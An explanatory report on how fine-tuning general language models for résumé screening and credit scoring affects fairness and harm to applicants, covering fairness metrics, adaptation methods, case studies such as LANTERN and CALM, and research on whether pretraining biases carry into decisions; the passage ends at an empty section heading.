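# How Fine-Tuning a General-Purpose Language Model for Hiring or Credit Scoring Changes the Harm It Can Do

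## What changes when a language model starts to judge applicants

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word or word fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers supply such models for general use, and the same one can draft a letter or summarise a contract. A firm can train the model further on its own records to do one narrow job, such as ranking résumés or estimating whether a borrower will repay. The output then informs a decision about someone who did not choose the model and may not know that it exists. The *base model* is the general-purpose model as its developer supplies it. The *adapted system* is the further-trained model together with the information it receives, its cut-off score and its place in the employer's or lender's procedure.

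### From predicting text to reproducing decisions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment in a very large body of text. Nobody marks which statements in the text are true or fair. The model learns grammar, facts and recurring associations between groups of people and occupations or incomes in the same way, because they all help it predict text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that skewed text can lead a model to encode assumptions about who is qualified, creditworthy or deserving of a service.

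A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so developers add post-training to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. They typically train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better, and these judgements reflect those people's own norms of professionalism and risk. Post-training may also leave much of what the model learned in pretraining in place. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods mainly teach a model to avoid generating undesirable text, rather than balancing its associations with different groups. If that is right, a base model that never writes that women are worse borrowers may still carry the association in its weights.

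Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a single task. Each example pairs an input, such as a résumé, with a label, the recorded answer the model should reproduce, such as "invited to interview" or "repaid". Training adjusts the model's weights until its output matches the labels, so success now means agreeing with a firm's records rather than giving answers people like. In prompting, the user writes an instruction ("rate this candidate from 1 to 5") and leaves the weights unchanged. Most published audits of language models in hiring test prompted general models, so their results do not automatically apply to fine-tuned ones.

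*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes résumé screening as an early stage of review in which an automated system narrows a large set of applicants to those who seem to suit the role best. Screening determines whose application a recruiter reads, though seldom who gets the job. In their simulation, Wilson and Caliskan kept the 10 percent of résumés whose text best matched each job description. In a real hiring process, the other 90 percent might get no later chance to impress anyone. They cite an estimate that 98.4 percent of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring, but that figure covers AI of every kind and doesn't show how many employers fine-tune a language model.

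Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender compares the estimate with a cut-off to approve or refuse the loan, and may also use it to set the size of the loan and the interest rate. The harm varies in degree, because even a borrower who gets the loan can pay more for it than the real risk warrants.

| | Base model, used as a general assistant | Adapted system, used for hiring or credit |
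|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The user, or the group that the text describes | Applicants, who are not the users |
| What the harm is | Demeaning, stereotyped or false text | A lost interview, job or loan, or a worse price |
| How an error shows itself | In words that a reader can see and judge | In a refusal that looks like any other; a pattern appears only across many cases |
| Who can contest it | The user, on the spot | The applicant, who must first learn that a model played a part |

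Even the firm has trouble seeing errors in the right-hand column. An employer finds out how its recruits perform and a lender finds out which borrowers default, but neither usually learns how the people it turned away would have done, and the applicant knows even less. Wilson and Caliskan contrast this with credit reports and background checks, where US law has for over fifty years required employers to notify applicants and given applicants a way to dispute inaccurate information. They propose something similar for AI screening.

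### Harm by words and harm by decisions

Researchers call the loss of a job, loan or other good an allocative (or allocational) harm, and the demeaning or stereotyping of a group a representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. It adds that language-processing systems, like image-recognition systems, do not typically allocate resources and are therefore less prone to allocative harm. That reasoning no longer applies when a language model is adapted for hiring or credit, because the model then helps allocate jobs or loans.

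Fine-tuning can also remove some harms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) treats representational harm as the real-world effect of particular kinds of system behaviour, much as an insult affects those who hear it. A fine-tuned screener that outputs only a score between 0 and 1 has little opportunity to insult anyone, but its score can still rest on the stereotype that an insult would have expressed. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harms often contribute to allocative ones and also do damage in their own right.

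What lies upstream can be measured before anybody puts the model to use. *Intrinsic bias* means skewed associations inside a model, measured apart from any particular application. One of the test questions that Arzaghi and colleagues use is "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They take the probability that the model assigns to each word as its next output, rescale the two so that they add up to 1, and record the distance between them:

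gap = | p(stereotypical answer) − p(other answer) |

Suppose a model gives "women" a probability of 0.06 and "men" 0.02. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.50. A balanced model would have a gap close to zero.

*Downstream disparity*, which much of the literature calls extrinsic bias, is a difference between groups in the decisions or errors of an adapted system. An intrinsic bias does not necessarily produce one. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a model that handles African American English badly, which may hurt Black people in some uses but may do no harm when the task is to describe plants. Unlike descriptions of plants, résumés and loan applications are full of details about the people who wrote them.

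### Putting numbers on unfairness

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and the system selects 300 from A and 210 from B. The selection rates are 30 and 21 percent. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between these rates, 9 percentage points. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 21 / 30 = 0.70. These two measures can give very different impressions when few applicants are selected. If the system selected only 30 people from A and 21 from B, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would be only 0.9 percentage points.

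An impact ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US employment practice. The threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in 1978 federal guidelines, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) and other agencies have used as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer selects three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would erase the gap.

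The rule's official standing is now in doubt, though its arithmetic remains useful whatever happens to the threshold. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations after a Justice Department opinion found them unlawful. The EEOC also plans to rescind them. The *National Law Review* reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and that no final rule had yet been issued.

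Neither figure measures whether the system selected the right people. Measuring that requires a true outcome for each applicant, that is, whether the person would have done the job well or repaid the loan. The *equalized odds difference* is the gap between two groups' error rates, calculated separately for people with good and bad true outcomes. The table below keeps the same group A, adds true outcomes, and compares it with two hypothetical versions of group B.

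| | Group A | Group B, fewer selected | Group B, as many selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 400 | 220 | 400 |
| Selected in all | 300 | 210 | 300 |
| Selected among those who would do well | 240 (60%) | 132 (60%) | 180 (45%) |
| Selected among those who would not | 60 (10%) | 78 (10%) | 120 (20%) |
| Demographic parity difference from A | – | 9 points | 0 |
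| Impact ratio | – | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Equalized odds difference from A | – | 0 and 0 | 15 and 10 points |

In the last column, the system turns away 55 percent of the capable people in group B and 40 percent of those in group A. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would find nothing wrong, because the two groups' rates match. Sixty people in B lose an interview that equally capable people in A receive. Their places go to applicants who will not do well, which may in time make group B's record look worse than it should.

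The middle column has the opposite pattern. Group B gets fewer places even though the error rates are identical, because only 220 of its members would do the job well. Whether that is fair depends on what produced the figure of 220. It may reflect real differences in preparation, which may themselves have unjust causes, or it may come from supervisors who rated equal work unequally. No formula can distinguish these explanations, and the equalized odds difference is only as reliable as the outcome data used to calculate it.

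The same numbers show how unfair decisions differ from merely inaccurate ones. The system misjudges 22 percent of the people in group A, which is bad for the capable applicants it rejects. If it made each kind of error at the same rate in every group, it would be inaccurate without treating any group worse by these measures. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal across groups, or different for a justifiable reason. But equal accuracy is also a weak guarantee of fairness. In the middle column, the system judges 83 percent of group B correctly and only 78 percent of group A, yet group B still gets fewer places.

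All these measures describe decisions, but a model often outputs a score, and the step from score to decision matters more than one might expect. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested this step with ten general models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. They gave the models résumés for four real job openings, with names that signalled sex and ethnicity, then ranked the candidates by score and simulated selecting the top one or two from pools of eight. The gap between two groups' average scores, a common bias measure, barely correlated with the gap in selection rates (0.13) or with the gap among qualified candidates (−0.02). For a measure based on how often a member of one group ranked above a member of the other, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88.

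This is probably because the résumé scores were lopsided, with extreme outliers, so the averages didn't reflect what happened at the top of the list. On a second task, grading essays, the scores were more evenly spread and the average gap did much better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.70. The résumé test was small and artificial (another language model wrote the résumés, six for each job), but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuned models. When there are few places, a group can lose out even if its average score is the same as other groups'.

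### What a test of the base model could reveal

Bommasani, Khani and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of the whole problem in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report on large models that a developer trains once and many others then adapt. They argued that such a model has no specified purpose before adaptation, and that its latent biases can be measured directly but cause harm only when somebody adapts the model and applies it. It is then hard to trace a harm to its source, because the original training data, the adaptation data and the choices of two different firms may all have contributed. They found no established route by which a complaint to the firm that built the application would reach the developer of the underlying model.

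They also expected the base model's internal properties to determine many of the eventual harms to a significant degree, because the base model supplies most of the capability and adaptation is generally light. The report's discussion of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, was more guarded, acknowledging that nobody knew how far the many adaptations of one model share the same mechanisms. If they share most of them, a careful study of the base model tells us about all its descendants; otherwise, each adaptation needs its own examination.

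The evidence is still mixed on whether bias measured in a language model itself (intrinsic bias) predicts bias in the decisions it is used to make (downstream bias). *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites several studies in which the two measures do not reliably move together. Arzaghi and colleagues, whose experiments included fine-tuned classifiers, reduced intrinsic gender bias and saw fairer decisions in most of their settings. The question matters because a developer can test a base model once, before release, for every later user. If those tests predict little about the harms of adapted systems, testing falls to each employer and lender that adapts the model, and to whoever is in a position to check their work.

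## How a general model is turned into a résumé screener or credit scorer

An employer or lender that adapts a language model has to pick a base model, convert each application to text, choose the answers the model should learn, and train it. The employer or lender then sets a cut-off score and decides what happens to applicants who fall below it. Each of these choices can change who gets the interview or the loan, even though most look like engineering decisions.

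### Choosing a model and writing the application as text

Few firms build their own language model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 63 percent of the financial firms it surveyed ran internal workflows on models from outside developers, and that 76 percent used OpenAI's models. The base model determines which associations the adapted system starts with, and lenders that start from the same model may share its errors.

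A credit file is usually a table, whereas a language model takes text. Researchers call the conversion *serialization*. The simplest method puts each value into a fixed sentence. Here is an invented applicant, written with the sentence templates that *ReSS* (2026) applies to a home-loan dataset:

> The gender of the applicant is female. The marital status of the applicant is married. The number of dependents is 2. The education level of the applicant is graduate. The self-employment status is no. The applicant income is 4200. The coapplicant income is 1500. The loan amount is 120. The loan amount term is 360. The credit history value is 1. The property area is semi-urban.

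A conventional scoring model would receive the applicant's sex as a 0 or a 1, which has no meaning beyond its relation to repayment in the lender's own data. The language model receives the word "female" and can draw on whatever it learned about that word in pretraining. The lender can delete the sentence that states the applicant's sex, but the second income and the property area may still act as proxies, details from which the model can infer a protected trait.

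The same facts can also be written as a list, a web table or a sentence that a loan officer might write. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, compared these formats on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and found that the format affected both accuracy and the gap between men and women. They prompted ten models without fine-tuning them. For some of the models, they also checked which parts of the text affected the output. On the US data, the loan's identification number influenced most decisions, although it has no bearing on repayment and was in the text only because the table had a column for it.

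Credit bureau records need more work because they start out as strings of codes. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the Canadian financial firm Wealthsimple that translates the codes into plain English "credit stories". The stories cover a person's existing accounts, applications for credit and debts in collection. Whoever writes the translation rules decides which parts of a person's financial history the model can take into account.

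### Choosing the answers to learn from

A training label can record what a lender decided or what a borrower later did, and the two are easy to confuse. *TabXLLM* (2025) gives a model eleven facts about a home-loan applicant and asks whether the loan will be approved. Azime and colleagues use a table with the same eleven columns, apparently from the same public dataset, but ask whether the applicant is likely to repay. A model trained on approvals learns to imitate loan officers, including any who were unfair, instead of learning from repayment records how borrowers behave.

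Even a repayment label involves judgement. Shamsi and colleagues count a customer as a bad risk if, within 18 months, the lender wrote off the account as uncollectible or payments were at least 90 days late. They note that a write-off can follow a death, so the label can group customers who died with those who failed to pay. Their data also include only people who had opened a new credit card, so the model learns nothing about rejected applicants.

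### Four ways to adapt the model

A firm can adapt a model in four main ways, which differ in how much of the model they change. The right-hand column of the table shows how many numbers training can alter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of weights. A large model contains many such matrices.

| Route | What changes | Trainable numbers for the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only the instruction | 0 |
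| Frozen embeddings with a classifier | A small classifier outside the model | 0 |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Two thin matrices added to the original | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning | The matrix itself | 16,777,216 |

**Prompting** does not change the model's weights. The prompt may include a few solved cases. In tests by Azime and colleagues, adding two to eight of these improved predictions but had no consistent effect on fairness. Without them, and with the data in its default format, none of the ten models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have long used. Other researchers had already fine-tuned two of the ten for finance, but a model fine-tuned for finance is not necessarily a credit scorer. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, includes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance, economics and business in general,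 which still needs a prompt for each decision.

With **frozen embeddings**, the language model only converts each application into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A separate classifier learns to turn that list into a probability. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, a simple classifier learns one weight for each, plus a constant. This training doesn't change the language model's own associations, but if the embedding contains information about an applicant's sex or ethnicity, the classifier can use that information whenever it helps match the labels.

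**Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, trains a small addition to the model's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the original matrix W₀ fixed and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank, *r*, is small, so training adjusts only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. Training then adjusts 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

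A small addition can have a large effect, because the model adds BA to W₀ every time it processes an application. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on a range of general language tests, but they didn't study fairness. LoRA also reduces the storage needed to keep many versions of one model. They estimated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A recruitment software company could keep a separate version for every client, but it would then have to test each one.

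**Full fine-tuning** can change every weight, so the training labels can alter the model more than they can with other methods, for better or worse. Shamsi and colleagues train their whole system together, including three copies of FinBERT, a small language model pretrained on financial text. Each copy processes a different part of the credit story.

### What training rewards

Apart from prompting, all these routes need a measure of error to reduce. For a yes/no label the usual one is cross-entropy. Let *y* be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, and let *p* be the model's estimated probability of default. The loss for that borrower is

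L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the borrower defaulted, an estimated default probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The formula doesn't include group membership, so a model can reach a low average by fitting the majority well and a small minority badly. A model that answers in words learns in much the same way, with a loss equal to −log of the probability it gave to the correct word.

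Defaults are rare, which causes a further problem. In the data that Shamsi and colleagues used, fewer than 5 percent of customers defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right more than 95 percent of the time. To prevent this, they give defaults extra weight in the loss. The remedy distorts the scores. If a borrower's true risk is π and each default counts *w* times, the estimate that minimises the expected loss is

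*p* = *w*π / (*w*π + 1 − π)

If the true risk is 5 percent and the weight is 19 (an illustrative figure), *p* is 0.5. A lender who read *p* as the borrower's actual risk would overstate that risk tenfold.

### From a score to a refusal

A firm turns scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off. Suppose a lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*) × 500 is greater than *p* × 4,500, or when *p*, the probability of default, is below 0.10. The borrower with a 5 percent risk should therefore get the loan. But if the lender applies this cut-off to the distorted scores above, it will refuse that borrower, whose score is 0.5. The correct cut-off on that scale would be about 0.68. This mistake would hurt applicants of every group and cost the lender money.

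Some systems have no visible cut-off. A model that answers "good" or "bad" normally gives whichever word it assigns the higher probability, which in effect sets the cut-off at even odds. The firm may never have considered whether that cut-off suits its business or its applicants.

The firm also chooses who, if anyone, reviews the model's output. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports an experiment with five language models, fine-tuned on financial reports to assist human underwriters of small-business loans. Llama 3 8B did best. BERT, an older model, did worst. Its precision was 0.18 after three rounds of improvement with human experts, so fewer than one in five of its positive answers were correct. An underwriter would have to overrule most of those answers, while an automatic process would let them through.

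In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 21 percent of software vendors offered products that at most make recommendations and leave the decision to a person, and 24 percent offered products that can run without human involvement. These figures cover every financial task, including fraud alerts, so they don't show how many loan refusals are automatic.

### LANTERN: job-fit ratings at LinkedIn

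*LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that LinkedIn runs on its job pages to compare a member's profile with a job description and rate the fit as low, medium or high. Members can ask for a written explanation, which goes through the requirements one by one. The rating is for the job seeker, not the employer, so a wrong rating does not reject anybody. It can still keep someone from getting a job, because the system recommends applying when the fit is high and looking at alternatives when it is low.

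The labels come mainly from other language models. LinkedIn first prompted a powerful commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to pick out a job's requirements, compare them with a profile and produce a rating with reasons. Expert annotators kept only the high-quality answers. LinkedIn then made its own "teacher" by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights, on these answers. The teacher labelled a far larger set of profiles and jobs, and a smaller model learned from those labels to give the ratings, a process called *distillation*. LinkedIn also used signals from members' behaviour to add examples of poor matches.

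Fu and colleagues chose this method because labels based on users' behaviour are often noisy and biased, and hand-made labels are slow and expensive to produce. The method avoids copying recruiters' past decisions directly, but it treats the commercial model's judgement as the correct answer, so any bias in that judgement passes to the smaller models. The human reviewers looked for invented facts and unsupported reasoning. Someone checking one profile at a time can catch these, but will probably not notice if equally qualified women and men get different ratings on average.

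LinkedIn's live system uses a model with 0.4 billion parameters for most ratings and another with 1.5 billion for explanations. Members request explanations much less often than ratings, so LinkedIn could make the rating model small and fast. Because the rating and the explanation come from different models, they may be inconsistent.

Fu and colleagues measured how closely the system's written explanations overlapped with the teacher's, and human evaluators rated the system's explanations about as good as the commercial model's. LinkedIn keeps the accuracy of the ratings confidential, but Fu and colleagues reported that their best version was 1.39 percent more accurate than a baseline built on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. After launch, the rate at which members applied for jobs rose by 0.24 percent, and qualified applications rose by 0.28 percent.

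LANTERN reports no comparison by sex, ethnicity or age. The rise in total applications doesn't rule out a fall in one group's applications. The paper is good evidence that a fine-tuned language model can work at scale in a job market, but we don't know whether the model treats groups equally.

### CALM: an early credit model

In *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model for credit and then tested it for bias between groups, a rare combination. Their model, CALM, is old by current standards. They used LoRA to train the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama2-chat on over 45,000 examples, each pairing an instruction and a serialized record with the correct answer, such as "good" or "bad". They tested the result on nine public datasets covering credit scoring, fraud, company bankruptcy and insurance claims, and had kept three of those datasets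 out of training.

The table shows accuracy on the three credit-scoring datasets. The figures for specialised models come from earlier studies, so the comparison is approximate.

| | Llama2-chat, before fine-tuning | CALM | GPT-4, prompted | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.475 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.804 |
| Australia | 0.432 | 0.518 | 0.748 | 0.902 |
| Lending Club (not in CALM's training) | 0.809 | 0.571 | 0.762 | 0.777 |

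Fine-tuning helped on the two datasets that CALM had trained on, but CALM remained 24 and 38 percentage points behind the specialised models. On Lending Club, a set of US peer-to-peer loans, it gave no usable answer in 29 percent of cases. Llama2-chat scored high on the same data, but a model would get the same score by calling nearly every loan good. CALM improved at spotting fraud, but its credit-scoring results don't support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that language models can match or even surpass conventional ones.

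They used two measures of bias. The *equal opportunity difference* is the gap between groups in how often the model approves creditworthy people. The *average odds difference* is the mean of that gap and the gap in how often it approves people who are not creditworthy. A negative number means the model was less favourable to the group named in the table. They advise caution when either measure is more than 10 points from zero.

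| CALM on the German data | Women | Older applicants (divided at 45) | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −12.1 points | −7.5 points | −25.0 points |
| Average odds difference | −11.6 points | −10.3 points | −20.7 points |

Feng and colleagues attribute the gap for foreign workers to the training data, in which foreign workers were labeled "good" at only 0.75 times the rate of other applicants. That is plausible, but label imbalance can't be the only cause of such gaps, because CALM also passed the 10-point warning level on both measures for gender, where the labels were close to balanced. All these figures are rough because the test set had only 300 applicants.

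The bias tests covered CALM, ChatGPT and GPT-4, but not Llama2-chat, the model CALM was fine-tuned from. The results therefore can't show how much of CALM's bias came from fine-tuning and how much was already there. ChatGPT and GPT-4 don't settle the question, because their results differ widely. GPT-4's equal opportunity difference favoured foreign workers by 28.9 points, while ChatGPT's was close to zero.

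### How common these systems are

Nobody seems to have counted how many lenders use fine-tuned language models to make credit decisions. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 54 percent of financial firms were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting, though most of these had not fully deployed it. That figure covers every kind of AI, and the Centre lists credit underwriting as a common use of classical machine learning, such as logistic regression and decision trees. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that most institutions surveyed were testing generative AI somewhere in their credit business. But a bank may use a language model only to summarise documents or draft letters, and score applicants with an older model.

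Research also suggests that actual use is limited. Shamsi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that few studies had explored language models for predicting credit risk. They present LendNova as the first practical deployment on an industrial scale. However, their published results come from customers who applied for credit cards before September 2018, and they report no comparison between groups. The model ranked customers by risk slightly less well than the credit bureau's score did. Its main attraction was that it works from raw records, which saves the lender the cost of buying the bureau's ready-made summaries.

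In hiring, LANTERN shows that at least one very large platform uses fine-tuned language models, but it uses them to advise job seekers. No one seems to have counted the employers that use such models to screen applicants.

Banks also train neural networks directly on sequences of payments and account movements. These networks can resemble language models in design, and they predict a customer's behaviour from past transactions much as a language model predicts the next word. Because they learn from financial records, they can't have absorbed stereotypes from books or websites, though they can still learn unfair patterns from the records. LendNova, by contrast, translates its records into English and gives them to a model pretrained on text, which could have absorbed such stereotypes.

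## How associations from pretraining carry over into decisions

A base model that associates women with unpaid debts might refuse more women once it is fine-tuned for credit scoring. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this idea the *bias transfer hypothesis*. It holds that a model absorbs stereotypes in pretraining, keeps them through fine-tuning, and then does harm in the task it was fine-tuned for. A weaker version holds only that the pretrained model determines most of the eventual harm.

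### Tests in which the fine-tuning data mattered more

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model that had only been pretrained, on two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from their online biographies, using a dataset of over 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. This loosely resembles résumé screening, because a recruiter who used such a model to search for surgeons would miss any surgeon it failed to recognise. The researchers deleted the pronouns from the biographies but recorded them separately, to compare results for people described as "she" and people described as "he". The second task was to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the harm was a false alarm, such as flagging a harmless comment because it contained the word "gay".

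Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how strongly the model linked each occupation with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They then altered the pretrained model in several ways. In some versions they used a debiasing algorithm that subtracts the gender component from the model's representations of words. In others they added random noise or replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

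Contrary to the hypothesis, these changes barely altered the fine-tuned model's disparities on the biographies. However strongly the researchers applied the debiasing algorithm, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even the models without pretraining had almost the same pattern of errors across occupations as the ordinary model (a correlation of 0.93). Those models had never processed the web text that supposedly supplies the stereotypes, so they must have learned the pattern from the biographies. On the toxicity task, skipping pretraining did modestly reduce the typical bias, but not the largest biases.

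The model's original associations correlated with its final disparities (0.43 for occupations), but that alone doesn't show transfer. Steed and colleagues argue that both come from a common source, since web pages and biographies reflect the same society. They used a regression to separate the influence of the original associations from that of the biographies. A 10 percent rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5 percent rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Lowering the original association by about as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses went with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio.

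Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of this design at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, a similar model, and got similar results. In both studies, balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation made almost no difference to the pretrained model. Baksi and colleagues then tried removing proxies for gender by using BERT's representations to find the 75 words in the biographies closest to "he" and "she", deleting them from the training text, and fine-tuning again. The disparity shrank for every occupation.

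Neither study involved hiring decisions or loans, and both used models that are tiny by current standards. Both studies also had over 100,000 fine-tuning examples for each task, while an employer may have only a few thousand.

### How an association can survive fine-tuning

One of Steed and colleagues' experiments did show an effect of pretraining. They deleted from the toxicity data every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and trained again. The pretrained model's new pattern of errors closely matched its old one (a correlation of 0.93), while a model without pretraining showed almost no match (0.09). The pretrained model classed the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. They suspect it had learned this from abusive uses of the word on the web, and the new data contained nothing to correct it.

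Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this kind of survival with a simple linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature *x* of an application by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with the S-shaped function σ. Training on one example with label *y* moves the weights in proportion to

(σ(*w* · *x*) − *y*) *x*

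Because of the final *x*, an example changes a feature's weight only if the feature is present in that example. Suppose a résumé screener starts with a weight of −1 on membership in a women's engineering society, and nobody in the employer's training data belonged to one. Fine-tuning leaves this weight at −1, even if it changes all the others. If a later applicant would otherwise have a probability of 0.50, membership lowers it to 0.27. Testing on more of the employer's old records would miss the problem, because the feature is absent from those too.

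The argument also applies to combinations of features. When there are fewer training examples than features, the examples always leave some combinations unaffected. A language model is not linear, so this illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. But it suggests that pretrained associations are most likely to persist for the groups for which a firm has the fewest records.

Salman and colleagues experimented mostly on image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a pretraining dataset, then fine-tuned the model on other image tasks without squares. The fine-tuned models still made extra mistakes on images with a square. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network. Adding squares to random fine-tuning images corrected the problem when they let all the weights change, but not when they retrained only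 the last layer.

They found the same thing with a more natural bias. They pretrained a model on photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old people of both sexes. The model was still more likely to call a man old. A lender does the equivalent when it trains a classifier on a language model's frozen embeddings. If language models behave the same way, the lender can't count on balanced training data to remove the associations the base model learned in pretraining.

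### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Steed and colleagues. The researchers tested prompted models, whose weights stay fixed. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers recorded how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this both by letting the model continue a piece of text and by asking it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models.

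The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when one of the models, Llama 3 8B, received up to 100 solved examples, including examples chosen to contradict the stereotypes. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Several prompts meant to reduce bias were also tested, but none worked consistently across models and groups.

These correlations are less surprising than they look, because the same unchanged model answered nearly the same question twice. Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A correlation also describes only the pattern of a bias, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 percent with prompting, yet the correlation was still 0.94. The occupations stayed in roughly the same order, but the gap between "he" and "she" halved, and that reduction would matter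 a good deal to an applicant.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. Sivakumar and colleagues found that bias has a similar pattern before and after adaptation, and Steed and colleagues found that changing the model before adaptation hardly changes the outcome, but these findings can both be true. Differences in measurement add to the confusion. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, traces many contradictory findings to small differences in how researchers define their metrics. It also finds that the most common measure of bias in a language model does not predict fairness in later use.

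The content of the new training probably matters too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the instruction training that developers do after pretraining, rather than fine-tuning for one task. They looked at 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic lapses from rational judgement, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. Another was the framing effect, in which a person or model responds differently to the same fact in different words. A credit scorer with this bias might score "paid 90 percent of bills on time" higher than "paid 10 percent of bills late".

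To separate the influence of pretraining from that of instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random starting points, then compared the resulting models on their 32 bias scores. Models with the same pretraining formed tighter groups than models with the same instruction data. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter and better separated groups. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014.

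All of these scores are low, so pretraining explained more than the instruction data did but still didn't explain very much. The two models also differ in architecture, not just in pretraining text. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study, supports the same conclusion for social biases. It examined more than 780 saved versions of models from successive stages of training. Biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level stayed stable through post-training, with small shifts in some types of bias.

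General instruction data cover thousands of topics and seldom bear directly on a question such as whether women repay loans, but a lender's fine-tuning data may contain thousands of examples on that question. This difference would explain why the old associations survive post-training so well yet mattered so little in the biography experiments. It would also explain why they took over in the toxicity experiment as soon as the researchers deleted the relevant examples.

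### Balancing the base model before fine-tuning

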